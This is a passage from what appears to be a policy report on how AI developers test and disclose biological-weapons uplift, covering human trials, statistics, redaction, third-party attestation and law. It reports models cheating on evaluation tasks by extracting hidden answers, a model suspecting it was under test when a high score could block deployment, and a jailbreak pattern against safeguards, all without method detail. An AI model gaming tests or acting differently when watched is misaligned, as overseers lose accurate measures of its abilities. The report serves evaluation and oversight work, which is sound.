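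Thorough elicitation also costs money, which may deter developers more than secrecy does. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 14 million extra tokens per run and gained 0.3 points. Nobody should expect a developer to pay for that on every test. A cheaper rule would be to run each test at two or three token limits and go higher only where the score is still rising or is close to the threshold. Outside evaluators have less money than developers, and the network leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of a test count as good practice. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Until such predictions are reliable, a developer that stops early to save money can report where it stopped and that the score was still rising.

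## Human trials and what a null result rules out

Elicitation experiments show what skilled testers can get a model to do, while human uplift trials show what other people manage to do with it, including people who ask vague questions or trust wrong answers. A null result means that the group with the model did not do significantly better than the group without it. How strongly this supports a finding of no uplift depends largely on how many people took part and how many of them succeeded.

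The largest public trial in a physical laboratory is the 153-person study whose transcripts Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025 to test whether language models help novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in enough detail for outsiders to work out which effects the trial excludes.

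### How Active Site ran the trial

The researchers recruited adults in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to an AI arm and 76 to a control arm. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

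The control arm could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read online forums but not post on them. Filters on the laptops and the network blocked AI tools. The AI arm had the same resources plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which developers add to catch dangerous exchanges, so classifiers cannot explain a poor result. The models' own training could still have made them refuse requests.

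Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a sample of RNA. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol. Participants had to work out which reagents to request from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

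Hong and colleagues registered their design before participants started and their detailed analysis plan later, before the analysts knew who had used AI. Participants submitted samples under code numbers, and two couriers who did no grading mixed the samples from both arms, so the graders could not favour either arm. Participants knew which arm they were in, as they must in any trial of a chatbot, and this may have affected how they worked.

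Too few people succeeded for the statistical test the researchers had originally registered, so they switched to one suited to small counts. After the last session, they also lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original threshold, because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to realistically reach it. They made both changes before anyone doing the analysis knew which arm had done better, and they disclosed them.

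### Who finished the tasks

In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control arm. The table gives this result and the results for the five separate tasks. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so 1 means no difference and 2 means AI doubled the rate. The 95% interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. P is the chance of seeing a gap at least as favourable to AI as the one observed if AI made no difference.

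| Outcome | Gain with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main outcome) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
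| Producing the virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

None of these gaps was significant at the usual 5% level. The closest was the gap in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of the control arm. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant gap (P = 0.025). This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes people based on what they did after random assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike, and because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

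Participants in the AI arm also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI arm for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished the hard tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses results on the easier tasks to sharpen the estimates for the harder ones. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The estimate for the core sequence was lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This analysis deserves less weight than the registered comparison because the researchers chose it after the trial and it relies on the tasks being similar enough to pool. It is still a useful check, because it suggests a modest benefit, while the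 main outcome alone suggests a slight disadvantage.

### How many people a trial needs

The high P values do not show that AI had no effect, because the trial may have been too small to detect a real one. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

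The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people needed in each arm:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. In the Active Site trial, *p*₁ was 6.6%. If AI doubled the rate to 13.2%, the bracketed term would be 0.176 and the squared difference between the rates 0.00436, so *n* would be 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317.

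| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold (the pooled estimate for the core sequence) | 8.7% | About 2,500 |
| Twofold | 13.2% | 317 |
| Threefold | 19.8% | 99 |
| Fourfold | 26.4% | 51 |
| Fivefold | 33.0% | 32 |

With about 76 people in each arm, the trial was large enough to detect a fivefold rise but far too small to detect a doubling reliably. The smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting was a rise of a little over threefold, to about 22%, though the formula is only approximate when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI and needs about a fifth fewer people than a two-sided test, or roughly 250 per arm to detect a doubling. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from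 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers had planned for adequate power. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the core sequence, and about 75 people per arm would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high. Detecting a doubling from a baseline of 18.8% would have taken only about 86 people per arm, so the difficulty of the tasks weakened the trial more than its size did.

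Easier tasks would help up to a point, but once most of the control arm succeeds, AI has little room to improve the result, as Anthropic found in its eight-person pilot. The cell-growing task came close to this problem. Hong and colleagues had thought it depended on skills people usually learn from a mentor, but the control arm did much better than they had expected. Tracking intermediate steps can avoid both problems, since some steps will be neither too easy nor too hard.

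### What the interval leaves open

Power matters most when researchers design a trial. After the trial, the interval is a better guide to which effects the results rule out. For the core sequence, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. The data are compatible with a doubling, but not with a threefold or fivefold increase.

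The interval excludes any gain above 6.9 percentage points, including the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. It also excludes a 15-point gain, which Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial and a co-author of STREAM, gives in a METR post on the trial's lessons as an example of a result that would matter for policy.

The result depends on very few people. If seven of the 77 people in the AI arm had succeeded instead of four, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.38. Both "no significant uplift" and "novices with AI were 38% more likely to succeed" would then have been accurate. Readers can judge such summaries only if the report gives the counts.

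### Testing for the absence of uplift

An ordinary trial is poorly suited to showing that a model gives no uplift. The researchers start by assuming that the model has no effect and reject that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. Small samples, unreliable measurements and control participants who secretly use AI all make strong evidence less likely, so a badly run trial tends to end in a finding of no uplift. If ten people worked with a model and ten without, and one in each group succeeded, the difference would be zero, but the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates would run from roughly 0.07 to 14.

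Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the uplift is at least as large as a threshold chosen before the trial, and researchers must collect enough evidence to reject it. They calculate a confidence interval for the uplift and claim no meaningful uplift only if the interval's upper bound lies below the threshold. A full equivalence test also checks the lower bound, but a developer that wants to rule out dangerous uplift needs only the upper one.

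The main Active Site result would pass such a test with a threshold of fivefold or threefold and fail with a threshold of twofold. It would pass with a threshold of ten points and fail with one of five. These results are only illustrative, because Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit and did not claim equivalence, and because anyone who picks a threshold now already knows that the upper bound is 2.62.

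Showing that an effect is small also takes a large trial. Suppose 6.6% of people succeeded with or without the model. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 6.6 percentage points, researchers would need about 222 people in each arm, nearly three times as many as Active Site had. They would need even more if they stated the threshold as a ratio, because the baseline rate is itself uncertain.

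Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, give 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. They advise researchers to consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect, and to say in the abstract whether the trial was meant to show a benefit or the absence of one.

Another of their recommendations suits weapons trials less well. They want researchers to treat new claims about AI's effects as established only when P is below 0.005, because early false positives could mislead a young field. That is sensible for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. In a weapons trial, missing a real effect is the more dangerous error, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely. Detecting a doubling from the Active Site baseline would take about 540 people per arm at a two-sided threshold of 0.005, compared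 with 317 at the usual threshold. A developer that kept its trial small and adopted the stricter threshold could nearly always report finding no significant uplift.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Most earlier public trials, including RAND's 2024 study and OpenAI's study of GPT-4 in the same year, tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work. Those two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models several times since. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work were rare and either had ten or fewer participants or were short.

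In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reached a very different result from Active Site's with models of the same generation. Their novices answered biology questions and solved design problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

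The lower bound of that interval, 2.63, is just above the upper bound of the Active Site interval, 2.62. The two ratios measure different things, and giving an accurate answer on screen is several steps short of finishing a laboratory task. Even so, the contrast makes it hard to dismiss either study as a fluke. A developer that ran only computer-based trials would probably see large uplift, while one that ran only laboratory trials might report none.

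The positive study also has weaknesses. One cohort had only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, and the other had 47 people, most of whom did a single task. A few participants found some of the questions online. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, so their results are not directly comparable with the novices'. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through and report that it had no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants (about six people) used it, which is too few to support any conclusion.

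Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did using them. The participants were evidently not making full use of the models' abilities, even on tasks that required no laboratory skill. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### What a trial report has to state

CONSORT is the closest thing to a standard for reporting these trials, and Hong and colleagues say their study meets its 2025 version. An extension for medical AI, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items, including which version of the system people used and how they interacted with it. STREAM offers only preliminary advice on human trials. Kelly and colleagues supply much of the missing guidance, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

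For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies. One said readers of model cards often cannot tell what a study involved, and asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the paper mostly reflects the views of people outside those companies.

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a null result, with the Active Site trial as an example.

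| Detail | What the report should state | What Hong and colleagues state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | The size of each arm, the effect the trial could detect and the assumptions behind that figure | 77 with AI and 76 without, with planned and actual power |
| Recruitment and skill | Where participants came from, who was eligible and how experienced each arm was | Boston-area novices who averaged 5.0 (AI) and 4.4 (control) on a 30-point scale of biology experience |
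| Training with the AI | Its length and content, and whether both arms received it | Four hours for everyone, before assignment |
| Control arm's tools | What the arm could use, and how many people used AI anyway | Internet access with AI blocked; 4 of 76 admitted some AI use and 7 gave no answer |
| Dropouts | The number from each arm and how the analysis treats them | 12 control and 13 AI participants left or missed too many sessions, but stayed in the main analysis |
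| Time allowed | Hours per person, and whether people could study at home | 39 four-hour sessions, with no study at home |
| Model versions | Names, dates, safeguards and any changes during the trial | The models by name, with two added partway through and safety classifiers off |
| Planned outcomes | Every result the researchers planned to report, and every change of plan | The core sequence and all five tasks, with amendments |

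AI use in the control arm is the problem most likely to produce a false null, because it makes the two arms more alike. Readers can use the Active Site figures to estimate how much it affected the result. If the four people who admitted using AI and the seven who gave no answer had all received its full benefit, about 14% of the control arm would in effect have been in the AI arm, and the measured gap would have shrunk by the same proportion. That isn't enough to hide a large effect. Readers could not make this estimate if the report said only that the control arm "did not have access to AI".

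Paskov and colleagues list several ways to reduce such leakage, including separating the groups, lending out restricted laptops, monitoring the control arm, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit without penalty that they used AI.

Dropouts can also hide uplift. If the people who struggle most without AI quit, the control arm is left with its more able participants, and the AI arm's advantage looks smaller. In the Active Site trial, nearly equal numbers dropped out of each arm, so this probably had little effect.

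The list of planned outcomes protects against selective reporting. Readers of a no-uplift finding should worry that the developer left out outcomes that improved, whereas readers of a drug trial worry that the researchers published only those outcomes. A developer that reported only the core sequence from a trial like this one would have left out the faster progress and better results on growing cells, which are the main signs that the models helped.

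Kelly and colleagues also want trial reports to disclose funding and any support from the companies whose models are tested. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped to pay for the Active Site trial and had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped with the trial's design or operations. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over how the study was designed or run. Blinded grading also left little room for influence over the results, but readers are entitled to know that the companies had an interest in the outcome.

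### Objections to trials, and the replies

AI models change faster than researchers can run trials on them. Participants in the AI arm of Active Site's trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the result describes a changing set of models. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had newer ones. Unannounced updates are harder to deal with. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who noticed the same model refusing more requests than before and could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could solve this problem by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study, but the larger problem, that the result soon goes out of date, would remain.

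In his post for METR, Righetti accepts that a rigorous trial will not fit into the days or weeks between the end of a model's training and its release. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that developers run for every model are a good guide to real ability. He says the plan works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad trial result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It therefore doesn't work for open-weight models. Even with closed models, a developer could release several between trials. Anthropic released five models between June and early October 2026.

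Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost. He puts the price of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. At the same average, a trial with 317 people per arm would cost about $7.9 million, and probably less because most of the costs are fixed. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti suggests that companies pool their contributions to build permanent teams.

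A second common objection is that participants make poor use of the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped them diagnose failed experiments. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped.

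Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and argue that this counts against a simple link between use and success. But they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so this null result also does not rule out heavy users doing much better.

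Righetti replies that a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it, so it may understate what the model could contribute once users improve or someone builds better tools around it. He therefore wants trials to be one source of evidence among several. Underuse is not a flaw in a trial meant to show what novices can do with a model now. A developer that wants to know what they could do over the model's lifetime should train participants for longer or add an arm of experienced users.

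Other conditions of the trial made the work easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous process. But they had to stop after eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate the real effect.

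Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The trial tested one kind of threat, a person without laboratory skills following an established process. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a null result on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. Even a large trial with undergraduates is almost irrelevant to CB-2 and Critical, the thresholds at issue in the newest findings.

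Righetti agrees, though he thinks the result has useful lessons for other threats. He says it surprised most experts, led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, and settled a long-running disagreement about what novices can do unaided. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now, because these will be much harder to run. Experts are scarce, success at something new is hard to define, and research on novel weapons needs closer oversight. Security would also limit what the researchers could publish. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three had results that nobody expected to publish because of secrecy or commercial interests.

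## Withheld details: who sees them and who vouches for them

Paskov and colleagues note that researchers often leave key details of their methods out of published uplift studies for safety reasons. They think limits on disclosure probably explain why so few company staff agreed to speak to them. Outsiders therefore have to judge many no-uplift findings without some of the evidence. One remedy is attestation, in which the developer shows the missing details to an independent body and publishes that body's statement in the system card. The statement's value depends on what the body saw, how long it had and whether it was free to disagree.

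### What has to stay secret

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) for the international evaluation network, recommends as much openness as possible, with exceptions such as test content that would help someone build a weapon. A good test of weapons knowledge needs detailed questions and correct answers, so the answer key is hazardous. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked the question set, and perhaps write artificial examples, without releasing the questions.

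Methods of getting past safeguards are another exception, because a full account would give attackers instructions. Evaluators can still report that a method exists and how badly the safeguards failed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports, without explaining how to repeat the attack, that AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

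Evaluators also hide test questions to keep them out of training data, since a model that has seen the answers will score well whatever its ability. ISED argues that holding back a few questions is not enough, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training material. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers, and it reports only overall scores so that they cannot train a model on particular tasks. It also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do worse on them than on the others.

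Trade secrets are the fourth and most suspect reason for withholding details. Withholding a prompt or a training recipe mainly protects the company, while withholding an attack method protects the public. McCaslin and colleagues accept both kinds of omission, provided that an independent body vouches for the missing details.

### What can be published, and in what form

Few of the details readers need are dangerous in themselves. The table divides them roughly as McCaslin and colleagues and ISED recommend.

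| Part of the report | Publish in full | Publish with parts removed | Show only to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The type of attacker and the ability of concern | The stage of the attack that the test covers | How an attacker would carry out that stage |
| Questions | Their number and format, and who wrote them | One sample question and answer | The full set and the answer key |
| Elicitation | Model version, limits, attempts, staff hours and refusals | Prompts, scaffold and type of training data | Ways past the safeguards |
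| Scores | Averages, best results, margins of error and number of runs | The gain from each kind of extra effort | Transcripts of the most dangerous answers |
| Human trial | Size of each arm, skills, tools, time and number of successes | The grading rubric | The plans that participants wrote |
| Verdict | Rule-out score, decision rule and disagreements | The kinds of confidential evidence used | That evidence |

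The middle column is the hardest to get right, because a developer can remove so much that nothing useful remains. McCaslin and colleagues show how to avoid this with an invented sample question that requests a detailed protocol for enhancing a trait of a pathogen. They black out the names of the trait and the pathogen, but readers can still see that the answer must cover genetic targets, laboratory procedures, safety precautions and a way to check the result.

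The sample answer is blacked out in the same way, with a note of what each gap contained: four protocol steps of about 600 words in total, and three containment procedures of about 450 words. The imaginary developer adds that the question is at the test's 54th percentile for difficulty and has a typical level of detail. An attacker learns nothing from this, but a reader can tell that the test requires long, practical answers rather than recall of facts, which outsiders could not tell about Anthropic's 33 private questions.

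When SecureBio quoted GPT-5.5 refusing a protein-design task in a report, it replaced the purpose of the design and the names of the tools with short descriptions. Readers could still see that the model had refused and then named several correct tools. Counting refusals alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

Who decides on the redactions matters as much as what they cover. SecureBio withholds dangerous material if it falls under a list of topics that SecureBio thinks models should refuse to discuss, or if the people it consults from universities, civil society and governments advise withholding it. A developer may identify confidential business information in a draft but may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Every redacted system card should include such a statement, ideally from someone other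 than the developer.

### How attestation works

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model scored 47% on a private test of laboratory skill, below the developer's rule-out score of 60%. The developer withholds the questions, the prompts and the method it used to stop the model from refusing.

The developer first lists in its card each detail it has withheld, the reason, and the body that has seen it. A general remark such as "external experts reviewed our testing" is too vague, because readers cannot tell which of the withheld details the experts saw. McCaslin and colleagues require the developer to confirm that it shared the specific information it left out.

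The developer then hands over at least the unredacted report and the withheld items, but a serious reviewer will want more. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic staff. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

The reviewer next checks whether the withheld details support the public claim and whether the reasons for withholding them are good. METR (2026) received the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them. For the invented test, a reviewer would read the questions, check a sample of the answer key, and look at transcripts to see whether the model was refusing or really failing.

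Finally, the reviewer signs a statement, and the developer prints it unedited. A useful one might read:

> We received all 120 questions, the answer key, the prompts and the refusal records on 2 March. Two virologists on our staff read every question and thought the test suitable for ruling out expert skill. We reran 30 questions on the released model and got a similar score. We did not try to improve on the developer's prompts. The developer checked this statement for confidential information and requested no other changes.

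The fourth sentence is the most valuable because readers learn from it that nobody has checked the elicitation. Without it, they might assume the reviewer had approved everything.

### Reading, rerunning and agreeing

An outside body can vouch for a finding by stating that it read the evidence, that it reran the tests or ran its own, or that it agrees with the conclusion. It can make any one of these claims without the others.

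In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion, but wrote that it would probably disagree if it had to rely solely on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also told Anthropic to survey more of its staff and to give them a finer range of answers. If Anthropic had written only that "METR agrees with our assessment", the summary would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the quality of the evidence in its report.

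Running the tests does not always give a clear answer either. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of June 2026, to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

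METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. So although METR was an outside group that had run its own tests, it supported OpenAI's verdict mainly on other evidence.

In biology, SecureBio mostly runs its own benchmarks rather than repeating the developer's, and its public accounts of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not state whether it agrees with OpenAI's classification of either model. Separate testing is still useful, since a second team with different tests may catch what the first missed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists independent methods and extra expertise among the benefits of third-party assessment, alongside confirming a developer's claims. But including a SecureBio section in a model card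 does not by itself confirm the developer's finding. The Virology Capabilities Test is a partial exception, because both OpenAI and SecureBio run it and readers can compare the scores if the formats match.

### What outside evaluators have received

The table gives the access that evaluators had in five recent cases.

| Evaluator and subject | What it received | Timing | Control over publication |
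|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release versions with biological content filters off | 2–9 April 2026 | Own report; OpenAI could flag confidential business information |
| SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* | Several versions, including one without trained refusals | Before limited release on 26 June 2026 | Own report, with control over its methods |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final version, one without refusals, and the model's raw reasoning | Report published on 26 June 2026 | Non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI reviewed and approved the post |
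| METR, Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report | Review published in March 2026 | Own review, which marks conclusions that rely on non-public evidence |
| METR, Anthropic's report on automated research | Five passages removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Review published in May 2026 | Own review, marked in the same way |

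The two SecureBio reports show how much access affects what an evaluator can find. In April, OpenAI had turned off the filters around GPT-5.5, but the model still refused many requests, including so many on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. In June, OpenAI also supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. The launch version refused to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA suppliers' screening systems. The version without refusals set a new high score on that task, though the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with only the launch version could have reported the refusal but not the ability.

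A model tested through early access may change before release. The April version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on a SecureBio test of rare specialist knowledge in biology. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 68% on the same test, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%. The difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores may come from a later version of the model or changed settings. Either way, a statement about a pre-release version should name that version, and someone should repeat at least one test on the released model.

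Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can find things that scores don't show. Apollo, another outside evaluator, created a situation in which GPT-5.5 understood that a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these runs, compared with none of the comparison runs, so its correct answers are less reassuring than they first appear.

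Government institutes test models too, and their results often appear in the developers' documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, for example, has a section on biological tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), next to one on SecureBio's tests. Institutes can handle classified material that private groups cannot, so they are well suited to receive the most dangerous details. Because a developer's summary of an institute's results is still the developer's account, the institute should publish at least a short statement of its own, as SecureBio does.

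The main attempt at a common standard for evaluators is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio. It covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio explains publicly how it meets each part. For example, it asks for model versions without safety training, discloses which versions it received, and states in its report if its access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model. Evaluators wrote the standard and SecureBio reports on its own compliance, which leaves open the question of who checks the evaluators.

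OpenAI has also published what it thinks outside reports should contain: the claim under test, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for problems such as cheating and refusals. These requirements overlap heavily with STREAM's. But OpenAI makes them "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and does not propose that anyone check whether those concerns are real.

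### What the law requires

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. The European Union and California now require some disclosure, and New York will from January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a code of practice published in 2025. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model.

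| Question | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the details? | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk | The public; a state emergency office also gets summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| Elicitation | Covered: how testers ran each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities | No specific duty |
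| Sample sizes | Not listed separately, but at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | No specific duty |
| Decision rules | Covered: why the risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail | The framework must explain the thresholds |
| Negative results | Covered | Covered in summary |
| Redaction | Little from the AI Office's copy; more from the public summary | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
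| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU asks for far more detail, but most of it goes to officials. It requires nearly everything a reader needs to judge a no-uplift finding, including the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. All three of the 2025 cards graded against STREAM lacked those conditions. Outsiders benefit only if the AI Office studies the reports and acts on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

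SB 53 has the opposite weakness. Everyone can read the report, but a developer need only summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A sentence stating that biological tests showed no significant uplift could largely meet that duty. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years. The law does not routinely require any outside body to see that original or vouch for the finding. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This gives a no-uplift finding some legal weight that it would lack in a blog post.

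New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 addresses such audits. An audit would help readers of a no-uplift finding only if the auditor had to examine the tests. A company could pass an audit of whether it followed its own framework even if that framework did not cover elicitation or sample size.

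The EU may also gain the power to test models without a developer's invitation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model through its ordinary interface and by "further appropriate technical means". Draft rules would specify that these include the model's weights, the systems that run it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported this in its comments on the draft, arguing that some risks cannot be found through the ordinary interface and that clear rules would prevent long legal disputes. A consortium that includes SecureBio has a three-year contract to supply the Commission with biological tests, develop new ones and collect human scores for comparison.

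### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

The most common objection is that developers pay their evaluators. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it model access and free tokens. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Pooling would stop any one company from rewarding or punishing an evaluator. But the fund would need independent managers, because the Forum is the developers' own organization.

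Evaluators' dependence on developers for access may be a bigger problem than their dependence on them for money. Even an evaluator that takes no payment needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes one report can invite someone else next time. Public funding does not solve this unless the government also has a right of access, which is why the EU's draft rules matter more than any fund.

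A second objection concerns gag clauses. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

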